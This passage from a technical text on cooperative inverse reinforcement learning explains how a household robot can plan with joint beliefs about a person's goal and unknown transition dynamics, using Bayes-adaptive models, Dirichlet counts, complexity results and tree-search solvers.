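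Once R is in use, the same mistake is easy to miss. Under a strict prescription, an H who knows more than the prescription assumes will eventually do something that no θ explains, and the belief update will divide by zero. Most programs avoid this by assuming that people act with some noise. R then keeps running and treats H's corrections for the wheels as evidence about her goal, so its belief about which corner she wants shifts whenever the wheels change, even though her goal has not changed.

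## Keeping a belief about the dynamics beside the belief about the reward

When neither player knows ω, the coordinator plans with a belief over pairs (θ, ω). For the trolley, the ω part of that belief consists of three probabilities, one for each kind of wheel. But a designer can't always list the candidates. If all she knows is that a push will move the trolley somewhere, ω is a table of transition probabilities, and the belief is a distribution over tables. The coordinator can store such a distribution compactly by counting how often each outcome has happened.

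### Learning about a door by counting

Suppose the door from the kitchen to the garden sometimes sticks, and let ω be the fixed probability that it opens when someone pushes it. A common prior for ω is Beta(1,1), which makes every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The density of Beta(α, β) is proportional to $\omega^{\alpha-1}(1-\omega)^{\beta-1}$. The door opens with probability ω, so each time it does, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by ω, which adds one to α. Each time it sticks, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $1-\omega$, which adds one to β.

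If the first four pushes open the door three times and fail once, in any order, the belief becomes Beta(4,2). The next push then opens the door with probability α/(α+β) = 2/3.

Planning more than one push requires the counts as well as the mean of 2/3. If ω were exactly 2/3, two pushes in a row would both fail with probability 1/9. Under Beta(4,2), the first push fails with probability 1/3. That failure changes the belief to Beta(4,3), so the second push fails with probability 3/7, and both fail with probability 1/7. A planner that keeps only the mean therefore overestimates the chance that a second push will succeed after the first fails.

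The Dirichlet distribution extends the same counting method to more than two outcomes, with one count for each. In a CIRL game, each combination of a state and two actions has its own set of possible next states, so the counts form a table $n(s,a^H,a^R,s')$. The starting counts express the prior, as if the players had already watched a few transitions.

### The hyper-state

Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning*, trace the idea of planning with such a belief to Richard Bellman's work on adaptive control in 1961. The version with counts, which Duff developed in 2002, has the name Bayes-adaptive MDP. It replaces the state $s$ with a hyper-state $(s,n)$, which is the world state together with the current counts. For one agent with action $a$, hyper-states follow the rule

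$$T^+\big((s',n')\mid(s,n),a\big)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{\sum_{s''}n(s,a,s'')}\;\mathbf 1[n'=n+e_{s,a,s'}],$$

where $e_{s,a,s'}$ is a table of zeros with a single one in the entry for that transition. The fraction is the average of the unknown transition probability over all possible tables, weighted by the Dirichlet belief. The indicator reflects the fact that the update involves no chance: once the agent has seen where it landed, exactly one count goes up by one. The reward is the same as before, since it depends on the real state and action and not on the counts.

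The agent knows every term on the right-hand side. Even without knowing how the door behaves, it knows how likely each result is under its current belief about the door, and how that belief will change after each result. This turns the learning problem into a planning problem with known dynamics, though only relative to the prior.

Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau, in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs* (2008), extended the model to agents that can't see the world state. Such an agent doesn't know which transition took place, so it doesn't know which count to raise. They made the counts part of the hidden state, so the agent keeps a belief over pairs of a state and a count table. A second table counts how often each sensor reading came from each state. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* (2025) writes the resulting transition rule as four factors: the chance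 of the next state, the chance of the observation, and one update for each table.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) points out that the agent usually starts with a single table of counts. After a few steps it has a mixture of tables, one for each sequence of states that might have occurred. Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) warn in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* that the agent's belief over these tables might not converge. The ratios in the true count table converge to the true probabilities, but the agent never sees that table.

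A CIRL game with unknown dynamics avoids this trouble even though part of its state, θ, is hidden, because θ does not affect how the trolley rolls or whether the door opens. Both players see the rest of the state before and after each step, as well as both actions, so they always know which count to raise, and one table is enough.

A robot could also use counts to learn how the person behaves. In one test problem in the 2011 paper, a simulated robot learned the movement patterns of two simulated people as part of its unknown dynamics. A robot that learns about H this way can predict where she goes, but it has no θ, so it can't work out what she would want in a situation it hasn't seen.

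### A short list or a full table

The designer has to choose the prior over ω, and this choice strongly affects what R learns about the trolley. With a short list of candidates (straight, sticking, drifting), R stores a probability $c(\omega)$ for each and multiplies it by $T_\omega(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)$ after every transition. What R learns on one tile applies to all the others, so if the trolley drifts right by the sink, R expects it to drift right by the window too.

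A list also makes it easy to see which tests are informative. *Better Optimism By Bayes* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2014) describes a corridor with a reward at one end, where the agent knows everything except which end. The agent has two candidate models, each with probability one half. Both predict the same observations in the middle of the corridor, so the belief stays at one half until the agent reaches an end, where one observation shows which model is correct.

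With full Dirichlet tables, the designer doesn't have to guess how trolleys go wrong. If every starting count is positive, the belief rules out no transition, and with enough data on each combination of state and actions it converges to the true table. But the usual version treats each combination as a separate unknown, so a push by the sink has no effect on what R expects by the window. With 25 tiles, 25 pairs of actions and 25 possible next tiles, there are also 15,625 counts to keep.

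A full table with equal counts also biases R towards expecting the same push to have varied results. Suppose each of the 25 possible next tiles starts with a count of one, and a push then moves the trolley one tile to the left. R's probability that the same push will have the same result again is 2/26, or about 8%. After 25 identical results, it is only 52%. If the designer allows only the five tiles the trolley could plausibly reach (the four neighbours and the one it is on), the probability after 25 identical results is 87%.

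*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) mentions one useful compromise, parameter tying, which forces some of the unknown probabilities to share one posterior. For the trolley, the designer could assume that a given pair of actions has the same effect on every tile away from the walls. That leaves 25 pairs with five outcomes each.

| Prior over the trolley's dynamics | Numbers to store | What one push teaches | What R can't learn |
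|---|---|---|---|
| List of three kinds of wheel | 3 | How the trolley behaves on every tile | Any behaviour not on the list |
| Tied Dirichlet counts | 125 | What this pair of pushes does on every tile | That one patch of floor is rough |
| Full Dirichlet table | 15,625 | What this pair of pushes does on this tile | Anything about combinations nobody has tried |

A prior with the right general structure can help even when its details are wrong. Guez and his co-authors tested this with records of real mushrooms, each described by 22 attributes. Their agent received a reward of 5 for eating an edible mushroom, −15 for eating a poisonous one, and 0 for ignoring one. Their model allowed for more than $10^{24}$ different mushrooms, far too many for a table. Their prior assumed that mushrooms come in an unknown number of kinds. The records weren't generated that way, but the agent still earned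 a positive return with no examples to start from. The update for such a prior has no closed form, so the agent has to approximate it by sampling.

Data from similar systems can supply the starting numbers. *Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (Cleynen, de Saporta and colleagues, 2025) uses cancer treatment as its running example. Records of earlier patients calibrate the model, but some parameters may differ from one patient to the next. A trolley manufacturer could similarly calibrate a model with data from earlier trolleys, though some parameters may differ between trolleys.

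For a household robot, a sensible default is probably to give most of the probability to the short list of known kinds of wheel and a few per cent to a tied Dirichlet table as a catch-all. R then learns quickly if the list includes the trolley's kind of wheel, and slowly but correctly if the trolley does something that no candidate on the list predicts.

### One Bellman equation for both unknowns

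With counts for the dynamics and a belief $b$ over θ, the coordinator's recursion becomes

$$V(s,b,n)=\max_{\delta,\,a^R}\sum_{\theta}b(\theta)\Big[r(s,\delta(\theta),a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{n(s,\delta(\theta),a^R,s')}{\sum_{s''}n(s,\delta(\theta),a^R,s'')}\,V(s',b',n')\Big].$$

Term by term:

- $V(s,b,n)$ is the most reward the team can expect from here on, averaged over what H might want and how the world might work.
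- The maximum runs over the same prescriptions and actions as when the dynamics are known.
- $b(\theta)$ weighs each thing H might want, and $r$ is the immediate reward if she wants it.
- The fraction is the predicted probability of the next state. It takes the place of $T$.
- $V(s',b',n')$ is the value of continuing with both beliefs updated. The new $b'$ follows from H's action as before, and $n'$ has one more count for the transition that followed.

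The equation has no explicit bonus for learning. Pushing the door to see whether it opens is worthwhile only if knowing the answer leads to better choices later, and that benefit appears in $V(s',b',n')$. The same is true of a move by H that makes her goal clear. Ghavamzadeh and his co-authors note that the best policy under this kind of planning can collect less reward than the best policy for known dynamics, because it may have to use some actions to learn them.

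Two special cases help check the equation. If there is only one possible θ, the sum over θ disappears, leaving the Bellman equation of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, with H and R acting as one agent. If the counts are very large, adding one to them barely changes the fraction, and the equation reduces to the recursion for known dynamics.

For a short list of possible dynamics $T_\omega$, the fraction becomes $\sum_\omega c(\omega)T_\omega(s'\mid s,\delta(\theta),a^R)$, and the probabilities $c$ replace $n$. If R plans against a fixed model of H, it averages over $\pi^H(a^H\mid s,n,\theta)$ instead of using the prescription $\delta$. This policy depends on $n$ because H has also been watching the door and may avoid it once it has stuck a few times.

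### Why the two beliefs stay separate

The equation stores a belief about θ and a table of counts, rather than a joint distribution over θ and ω. This is correct only if θ and ω stay independent during the game. They do if neither player knows ω and the prior treats θ and ω as independent. None of the papers discussed here states this result for CIRL, but it follows from Bayes' rule.

Suppose that before a move the joint belief is $b(\theta)\,c(\omega)$, where $c$ is the distribution over dynamics (the Dirichlet, if the players keep counts). The coordinator issues δ and $a^R$, H plays $a^H$, and the world moves to $s'$. The new joint belief is

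$$b'(\theta,\omega)\;\propto\;\Big[b(\theta)\,\mathbf 1[\delta(\theta)=a^H]\Big]\;\Big[c(\omega)\,T_\omega(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\Big].$$

The first bracket contains only θ and the second only ω, so the normalised belief is again a product. The same argument holds at every later step, with H's action updating the belief about θ and the transition updating the belief about ω. It also holds if H is noisy, with the indicator replaced by $\pi^H(a^H\mid h,\theta)$, where $h$ is the shared history.

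The sticking door gives an example. After three openings and one failure, the belief about the door is Beta(4,2). H wants the trolley in either the garden or the pantry, and R gives each a probability of 0.5. She now turns towards the garden. Suppose she would do this with probability 0.8 if she wanted the garden and 0.2 if she wanted the pantry. R's belief in the garden becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8,$$

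and the belief about the door is still Beta(4,2). The probability that she wants the garden *and* the next push opens the door is simply $0.8\times 2/3$, or 8/15. If R then pushes the door and it sticks, the belief about the door becomes Beta(4,3), with a mean of 4/7, and the belief in the garden stays at 0.8.

The 0.8 and 0.2 may depend on what has happened at the door. If it had stuck ten times in a row, H might be less likely to turn towards it even when she wanted the garden, so R would have to use different numbers. The shared history affects how R should interpret her action, but R still learns nothing new about the door from the action itself.

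A product belief takes slightly less storage than a joint belief when the possible dynamics form a short list, and much less when they are tables. With four corners and three kinds of wheel, a joint belief needs eleven independent numbers and a product needs five. With Dirichlet tables, a joint belief could need a separate distribution over tables for each θ, while a product needs only one.

Although the two beliefs can be kept separately, planning has to consider them together. A push by H can show R which corner she wants and also test the wheels, and the best prescription accounts for both effects. Combining the solution of a CIRL game with the average dynamics and that of a Bayes-adaptive MDP with the average reward would miss that one push can do both.

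### The same game on a larger state space

Although ω itself can't join the world state of a CIRL game, the counts can, because both players can work them out from what they have seen. This gives a new game

$$M^+=\langle \mathcal S\times\mathcal N,\{\mathcal A^H,\mathcal A^R\},T^+,\{\Theta,r\},P_0^+,\gamma\rangle,$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the set of possible count tables, $T^+$ is the rule for hyper-states with the pair $(a^H,a^R)$ in place of $a$, and $P_0^+$ draws $(s_0,\theta)$ as before and sets the counts to their starting values.

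$M^+$ meets every requirement of an ordinary CIRL game. Both players observe the current hyper-state, both know $T^+$, only H observes θ, and the transitions don't depend on θ.

$M^+$ has the same solutions as the original game. Every history of the original game determines the counts, so the players have the same policies available in both games. After any history, and for any θ, each next state also has the same probability in both, given by the fraction in $T^+$. This relies on the product result, without which the probability of the next state could depend on θ. Each pair of policies therefore has the same expected reward in $M^+$ as in the original game averaged over the prior on ω.

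So Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applies to $M^+$, and there is an equivalent POMDP for a single coordinator. Their corollary also holds, with the hyper-state in place of the world state.

The hidden state space of this POMDP is infinite, because counts can grow forever, but the proof works for any number of states. Over a finite horizon, the problem is finite. For the door alone, $t$ pushes can lead to only $t+1$ different pairs of counts, because the order of the results doesn't matter. *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) notes that a Bayes-adaptive MDP has an exact solution for any finite horizon from a given state and set of counts, although the number of reachable hyper-states can grow exponentially with the horizon. The 2008 paper on Bayes-adaptive POMDPs proves that a planner can cap the counts and keep the error in the value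 as small as needed, since one more observation hardly changes an average of thousands.

Garrido-Merchán warns that a reduction valid for planning may be useless for learning, because carrying it out can require the transition probabilities that the learner lacks. Hyper-states avoid this problem because the planner needs only $T^+$, which it can compute from the prior, but "optimal" then means optimal on average under that prior.

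The closest published model is probably the Bayes-adaptive multiagent POMDP, which *Scalable Planning and Learning for Multiagent POMDPs* (2014) uses. It lets a team of agents plan with one belief over counts. However, agents in a multiagent POMDP share everything they observe, while in this game only H observes θ.

### When the product breaks

**H knows ω.** The factor for her action is $\mathbf 1[\delta(\theta,\omega)=a^H]$, which doesn't split into a part for θ and a part for ω. The counts are also no longer enough to determine R's belief about ω. If H walks around the house rather than use the garden door, R may reasonably suspect that the door sticks, even though nobody has pushed it and no count has changed. With a short list, R can still store a probability for each of the twelve combinations of corner and wheels. With full tables, the belief about ω generally stops being a Dirichlet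 distribution after H's first action, and R has to approximate it. This is a good reason to prefer a short list when H is likely to know the equipment.

**The prior is correlated.** An example is the link between gritty wheels and the garden door. H's action still depends only on θ and the shared history, so the damage is limited. The designer can give each θ its own starting table $n_\theta$, and every observed transition adds the same count to all of them. But transitions are now evidence about θ too:

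$$b'(\theta)\;\propto\;b(\theta)\,\mathbf 1[\delta(\theta)=a^H]\,\frac{n_\theta(s,a^H,a^R,s')}{\sum_{s''}n_\theta(s,a^H,a^R,s'')}.$$

If the wheels turn out to be gritty, R becomes more confident that H wants the garden door. Because the predicted transitions depend on θ, the game is no longer an ordinary CIRL game on hyper-states, though the coordinator's POMDP over world state, θ and ω still exists.

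**The players observe a reward that depends on ω.** Suppose a display shows both players a satisfaction score after each delivery, and the score drops if the trolley is in the wrong corner or the wheels have scratched the floor. A low score could then mean that R has misjudged H's goal or that the wheels drift, so R's beliefs about the two become linked. This happens only if the reward depends on ω and the players observe it. If the score depended only on θ, it would be further evidence about θ, and R's joint belief would still be a product. If the reward depended on ω but nobody observed it, R would average over ω when computing the expected reward. If only H saw the score, she would have private evidence about the wheels, which is a harder problem.

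For a single agent, Ross and colleagues handle an unknown reward function by adding a belief about it to the hyper-state and updating that belief whenever the agent receives a reward. The same approach can work here, but R would have to keep one joint belief about the reward and the dynamics.

### How to recognise a bad prior

The worst mistake is to give the true dynamics zero probability, because updating by Bayes' rule can never raise that probability above zero. Some convergence results rule this out by assumption. For example, a theorem on bandit problems in Ghavamzadeh and colleagues' survey requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the prior gives the true model positive probability.

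The trolley might have a loose wheel that makes it swerve at random, while the list contains only straight, sticking and drifting wheels. If R then observes a transition that is impossible under every candidate, the update divides by zero, which alerts the designer. If every candidate allows for some noise, R will instead become very sure of whichever fits least badly. The designer can recognise this when R is almost certain about the wheels but keeps mispredicting where the trolley will go. If the list includes a catch-all, its probability rises when the other candidates predict badly, which warns the designer.

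The same mistake can go unnoticed in count tables. Ross and colleagues' definition requires the counts for each combination of state and action to have a positive total, but individual counts can be zero. If the count for "the trolley tips over" is zero, R plans as if tipping were impossible. A program that adds one after each event will correct the entry only after the trolley has tipped and spilled the soup.

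Overconfidence is a milder problem, since more data can eventually correct it. In one of Ross and colleagues' experiments, a simulated robot used an unreliable sensor to judge which rocks were worth collecting. They gave it starting counts of one wrong reading and $k$ correct ones. With $k=16$, the robot overestimated its sensor's accuracy, earned poor rewards at first and took about 80 episodes to get close to the best achievable return. Robots with smaller values of $k$ recovered faster, and all the robots they tried came close to the best return within 100 episodes. Such a slow recovery may be unacceptable in a household, where it could mean 80 bad deliveries.

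A designer can catch overconfidence earlier by computing how probable the first few results were under the prior. If the door sticks four times in a row, the probability of that record under a flat prior, Beta(1,1), is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac45=\tfrac15$. Under Beta(16,1), which expects the door to open almost every time, it is 1/4,845. When the early results are a thousand times more probable under a flat prior than under the chosen prior, the chosen prior is probably wrong.

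The model also assumes that ω never changes, but it might. If a door opens on 50 of its first 100 pushes, R's belief goes from Beta(1,1) to Beta(51,51). If someone then oils the door and it opens on the next 20 pushes, R's estimate of the probability that it opens rises only from 0.50 to 0.58. A long run of outcomes that disagrees with the average suggests that the dynamics have changed and that R should give old counts less weight.

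Accurate predictions don't prove that the model is right, either. Ross and colleagues warn that an agent may predict its sensor readings well and its rewards badly if it has to learn both the transitions and its own sensors from uninformative priors, without seeing any reward. This can happen because many different models can explain the same readings. In CIRL, R sees no reward, and it avoids this problem only because both players see the world state directly. If R had to infer the trolley's position from a poor camera, it could predict every image correctly and still be wrong about where the trolley was.

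## What unknown dynamics add to the computation, and how to choose a solver

Even with a good prior, a solver still has to plan, which may require evaluating the Bellman equation over both beliefs at an enormous number of hyper-states. Complexity theory gives a first idea of the difficulty, although people often overinterpret its results.

### What the complexity classes imply

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the length of the problem's description, however long the computation takes. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it efficiently.

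The earlier results, that POMDPs are PSPACE-complete and Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, apply to deciding whether some policy earns at least a given expected reward, when the input lists every transition probability and the horizon is no longer than the number of states. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore solve every Dec-POMDP. The same holds for POMDPs if P and PSPACE differ, which is widely believed but unproven.

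The PSPACE result does not transfer directly to the coordinator's POMDP, because a full list of the coordinator's prescriptions would be exponentially long. But the solver can avoid storing that list by searching the shared histories depth first and keeping only the current path in memory. This means storing one prescription per step, a weight for each hidden combination, and the best value found so far. Each prescription lists one action for each thing the player might privately know. The search takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, so the finite-horizon game stays in PSPACE.

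This argument is a derivation, not a published theorem. It covers games in which neither player knows ω, only H does, or only R does. It also covers Dirichlet counts, since the counts after $t$ steps are the starting table plus $t$ additions. It fails when both players keep gathering private evidence, because a prescription then needs an entry for every private history, and the number of private histories grows exponentially.

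Unknown dynamics don't by themselves move the game into a harder complexity class, but private evidence about them can. Even a problem in PSPACE can take longer than the age of the universe to solve. A hardness result describes how the worst cases grow as problems get larger, so a particular instance may still be easy.

Longer horizons raise a separate problem, because some infinite-horizon planning questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in a 2003 paper that Laidlaw and colleagues cite. With discounting, a designer can closely approximate the solution by cutting the plan off after enough steps. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps carries less than 1% of the total weight.

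### How fast the trolley problem grows

The 15,625 counts in the trolley's full Dirichlet table are easy to store, but the planner must also consider how they might change. If a push could move the trolley to any tile, each step has $25\times25=625$ possible continuations, one for each combination of joint action and next tile. After $t$ steps there are up to $625^t$ histories, which is 390,625 for two steps and about $8\times10^{55}$ for 20. Some histories lead to the same counts, because a count table doesn't record the order of events, but there are still far too many different tables for the planner to consider them all.

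Suppose the designer assumes a single slip probability for the whole floor. Each push either works or slips, so $t$ pushes can lead to only $t+1$ pairs of counts, as with the sticking door. After 20 pushes there are 21 possible pairs.

This makes an exact solution possible when neither player knows the slip probability. Under a strict prescription, R's belief about the goal is just the prior restricted to the corners that H's actions haven't ruled out, and four corners have only 15 non-empty subsets. For a game of 20 steps with a push at every step, the solver has to consider at most

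$$25\times15\times(1+2+\dots+20)=78{,}750$$

situations. With 3,125 joint prescriptions in each, that is about 246 million evaluations, which a laptop can manage. Letting both players wait increases the total about sevenfold, since the number of pushes then varies too.

The choice of prior therefore affects the computation more than the choice of algorithm does. The number of separate unknowns the designer allows determines whether an exact solution is feasible for the same trolley.

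### Removing the exponential number of prescriptions

The remaining exponential factor is the number of rules that the coordinator could give H. Malik and colleagues remove it by planning in a different order. They first fix a conditional plan for R, $\sigma=(a^R,v)$, which consists of an action now and a rule $v$ that picks the next plan after seeing what H does. They then work out H's best response to it. With a reward that depends on both actions, and a plan that also reacts to the next state, their update is

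$$\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)=\max_{a^H}\Big[r(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a^H,a^R)\,\alpha_{v(a^H,s')}(s',\theta)\Big].$$

Here $\alpha_\sigma(s,\theta)$ is the value of R's plan if the state is $s$ and H wants θ. The solver works backwards from the last step, so it has already computed the values on the right-hand side.

The solver saves computation by taking the maximum over H's actions separately for each corner. Once R's plan is fixed, what H would do if she wanted the garden corner has no effect on how well things go if she wants the window corner, so the best rule for H combines the best action for each corner. The solver therefore compares $4\times5=20$ actions instead of $5^4=625$ rules. The coordinator's original recursion doesn't allow this separation, because changing H's action for one corner changes what R concludes from her actions for all the others.

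Malik and colleagues prove that the new update still finds an optimal pair of policies and reduces the time and memory for one step of value iteration by a factor of $|\mathcal A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. They tested it on the kitchen game with two ingredients. The last column shows their method.

| Recipes | Standard update (seconds) | Modified update (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 394.5 | 0.11 |
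| 4 | ran out of 16 GB of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | ran out of 16 GB of memory | 0.31 |

With three ingredients, the standard method found no solution in two hours, while theirs took five seconds. But both methods handled extra ingredients much worse than extra recipes. More ingredients give H more actions, and R's plan needs a continuation for each of them. With ten possible continuations and five actions for H, R has $5\times10^5$ plans before any pruning.

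They also extend the update to people who make mistakes by replacing the maximum with an average over H's actions, as long as her probabilities depend only on the values of those actions. Their optimality theorem, however, covers only a rational H. If H's good action leads to a value of 10 and her bad action to 0, and she chooses in proportion to the exponential of the value, the average is 9.9995. If R improves its response to the bad action, raising its value from 0 to 5, she chooses that action more often and the average falls to 9.967. Value iteration discards a plan for R whenever another is better from every state, so with a noisy H it can discard the plan that would have made her more likely to choose the good action.

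### Does the shortcut survive unknown dynamics?

Malik and colleagues describe H as having full information. Their update requires only the slightly weaker condition that H knows everything R knows, so that she can work out what R will do next. The answers below are derived from their update and the equivalences in the previous sections.

When neither player knows ω, H lacks full information, but the shortcut still works. The players can treat the hyper-state $(s,n)$ as the world state, and both of them see it. H's values become

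$$Q_H(s,n,a^H;\theta)=r(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\frac{n(s,a^H,a^R,s')}{\sum_{s''}n(s,a^H,a^R,s'')}\,\alpha_{v(a^H,s')}(s',n',\theta).$$

She can compute every term, so the solver can again choose her action separately for each θ. The number of prescriptions is therefore no longer a problem, though the number of hyper-states still is.

The shortcut helps most when H knows ω. She then has twelve possible types in the trolley example, and the solver makes $12\times5=60$ comparisons for each of R's plans and each tile, instead of checking about 244 million rules.

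The update fails when R knows ω and H doesn't. It would choose a separate action for each pair of corner and wheels, as if H could push harder on sticking wheels before learning that they stick. The result is an upper bound on the team's value, not a policy she can follow. Averaging over ω first doesn't fix this, because H's beliefs about the wheels depend on R's policy at earlier steps, which a solver working backwards hasn't computed yet.

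If both players gather private evidence, the shortcut fails for the same reason. If only H does, the shortcut still works because H still knows everything R knows, but her private readings become part of the hidden state and multiply its size. If H is mistaken about ω, the solver needs two sets of values, one under her model to predict her actions and one under R's model to score the result. Pruning is then unsafe, as it is with a noisy H.

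### Searching over sampled models

For problems too large for exact methods, the main alternative is Monte Carlo tree search. The planner simulates many futures from the current situation, stores the average result of each action at each point in a growing tree, and runs more simulations through the branches that seem promising. POMCP, the version for POMDPs, also samples a hidden state at the start of each simulation. Two extensions handle unknown dynamics. Guez and colleagues use BAMCP for problems where the state is visible, and Katt and colleagues developed BA-POMCP for problems where it is hidden.

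Combining these with Malik and colleagues' version of POMCP gives a solver for CIRL with unknown dynamics. The papers test the parts separately, so the combination is untested. One simulation would run as follows:

1. Draw a goal θ from R's belief and a complete model ω from the posterior over dynamics.
2. At each shared history $h$ in the tree, choose R's action $a$ by the largest value of $Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\log(N(h)+1)/N(h,a)}$, where $Q$ is the average return so far and the $N$s count visits. The square root favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
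3. Choose H's action in the same way, from a separate table of averages for the drawn θ.
4. Draw the next tile from $T_\omega$, and continue until the simulation leaves the tree. Add one new node there and finish with random actions.
5. Add the total reward to the averages at every node on the path.

After a few thousand simulations, R takes the action with the best average. The information case affects only the third step. If H doesn't know the wheels, her averages must depend on θ alone. If she does know them, the program keeps a separate table for each pair (θ, ω). Confusing the two cases would make the simulated H know more or less than the real one.

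A simulation can use the same ω throughout and still account for what the players learn about it along the way. In the sticking-door example, each simulation can draw one opening probability from the Beta(4,2) belief and keep it. Two pushes in a row then both fail in 1/7 of simulations, which is the correct figure, because draws with a low opening probability produce most of the failures. The simulations that reach the node "failed once" already contain the right mixture of opening probabilities, so the planner needn't update the belief inside the tree. Drawing a new probability from the original belief for each push would give 1/9, because it ignores what the players learn from the first failure.

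Katt and colleagues prove this equivalence for hidden states as well, and call the method root sampling. Guez and colleagues note that root sampling needs about $K$ samples from the posterior, instead of $TK$, for a search of depth $T$ with $K$ simulations. Katt and colleagues add two other ways to reduce computation. The first draws each transition from the average model given the current counts. It still raises the counts during the simulation, so planning continues to account for future learning. The second stores only the changes to the count table instead of copying the whole table each time.

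In their larger test, an agent looks after a network of computers that can fail at any step. The penalty is 10 per step for a failed computer, 20 for a reboot, and 1 for checking whether one computer works. With 1,000 simulations per decision and a limit of five seconds, the basic algorithm handled about 200,000 counts, and the combined version handled about five million, for ten computers. On six computers, the older method, a lookahead search, could search only one step ahead, which was too short to be useful.

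The six-computer comparison started the agents with accurate counts, so it measured how well they planned, not how well they learned. In separate tests on smaller problems, the agents started with inaccurate counts and their performance improved over 100 episodes. On the smallest problem, root sampling made the search slightly slower, because copying a tiny table takes almost no time.

*Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* applies the same kind of search to an assistant when the transition function is known but the person's reward function and biases are not. Each simulation draws a reward function and a set of biases. In 20 simulated runs of stock management, people with the advising assistant earned 185.5 on average, against 123.7 without help and 187.6 for automation with the true reward function. In 75 runs of day-trip planning, advice beat all the baselines, none of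 which gave advice, from the 18th interaction onwards. A version that could also change the plan directly beat them from the 8th. This is good evidence that the search can handle two kinds of unknown at once. Adding ω to the draw is easy to program, but the search then has to spread its simulations over more possibilities.

Tree search with either BAMCP or the adapted POMCP converges to the right values given enough simulations, but neither method has a useful accuracy guarantee for the number of simulations R has time to run before its next move. A short search can easily miss an experiment whose benefit appears only after 30 steps.

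### Factored models

Describing the state by features also saves effort. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* replaces the full table with a network that specifies which features affect which, and keeps counts only for those links. The trolley's tile has two features, its row and its column. If the next row depends only on the current row and the two actions, the row table needs $5\times25\times5=625$ counts. A matching column table needs another 625, so the total is 1,250 instead of 15,625. R also learns more from each push, because updating the row table changes its estimates for every tile in that row.

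The designer's choice of links limits which dynamics the model can learn. This model can't learn that one tile by the sink is rough, because the next row would then depend on the column as well. It also can't learn that the trolley tends to slip diagonally, because that would link the errors in the two features.

The paper also treats the network itself as unknown. The agent keeps a set of guesses, each with its own network and counts, and gives more weight to those that predict well. Eventually, nearly all the remaining guesses have the same network, which may be the wrong one. The agent therefore occasionally generates new guesses by sampling networks that fit its whole history. The method outperformed earlier ones on three problems, one of which was too large for full tables. For a household robot, it is probably safer for a designer to choose most of the links and for the robot to learn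 only the doubtful ones from data.

### Planning with one model at a time

The solvers that need the least computation use a single set of dynamics and solve the ordinary CIRL game for it. With four corners, this is the 100-state problem again. There are two common ways to choose the dynamics.

In **posterior sampling** (Thompson sampling), R draws one model at random from its belief, acts as if that model were true, and draws again later. R occasionally draws an unlikely model, so it tries things it is unsure about. In **planning on the best estimate**, R uses the average or most likely model and recalculates it when new data arrive.

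For example, suppose R has ten deliveries to make to the garden. Going round the house always works and earns 0.6. Going through the door earns 1 if it opens and 0 if it sticks, and R knows that the door either always opens or always sticks, with equal probability.

- On the best estimate, the door is worth 0.5, so R always goes round the house and earns 6.0. It never learns anything about the door, and its estimate never changes.
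- A Bayes-adaptive planner tries the door on the first delivery and then knows which route to use. It expects to earn $0.5\times10+0.5\times(9\times0.6)=7.7$.
- Posterior sampling amounts to a coin toss before each delivery until R has tried the door. Its expected total is about 7.5.

Planning with the best estimate gives no value to learning because the model stays the same throughout the plan. $V(s',b')$ doesn't depend on the counts, so no action can improve it by changing them. R may still learn by accident. For example, if the door had been worth 0.7 on average, R would have tried it straight away. The approach is reasonable when the counts are large, since one more observation then hardly affects any decision.

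Posterior sampling does badly when a test takes many steps. In Guez and colleagues' corridor, an agent that starts in the middle and redraws its model at every step keeps changing direction. If each end is ten steps away, it needs 100 steps on average to reach one, while the optimal agent picks a direction and arrives in ten. Redrawing less often fixes this but makes the agent slower to react to new evidence. On the mushroom task, the version that kept each draw for about 33 steps did worse than the one that redrew at every step, and both did worse than BAMCP.

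Having two players adds a problem that the single-agent papers don't face. If R draws a model privately, H can't know which CIRL solution R is following, and an action that means "garden" under one solution may mean "window" under another. The simplest remedy is to make the draw public, for example with a random seed that both players' policies share. That works between two programs, but with a real person, R would do better to interpret her through one stable model of her behaviour and use the random draw only to choose its own actions.

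### Large goal spaces and learned networks

All these methods need to sample or list possible goals, and none has been tested with nearly as many goals as a real household has. AssistanceZero, the algorithm Laidlaw and colleagues used for their house-building assistant, avoids this problem by using a neural network. Given the history so far, the network outputs probabilities for R's next action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the goal, and a prediction of H's next action. A tree search uses the last two to fill in what R can't see, and its results become training data for the network.

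Separating prediction from action let the assistant build much more of the house. Assistants trained with AssistanceZero built 27%, while those trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns both together from rewards, built at most 7% even after extensive tuning. The network also needs memory to track its belief about the goal, and without recurrent layers the assistant's contribution fell to about zero.

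In a study with 16 people, each participant built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. The sample is small and covers only one game, but the study is better evidence than simulation alone because AssistanceZero had trained only with simulated partners.

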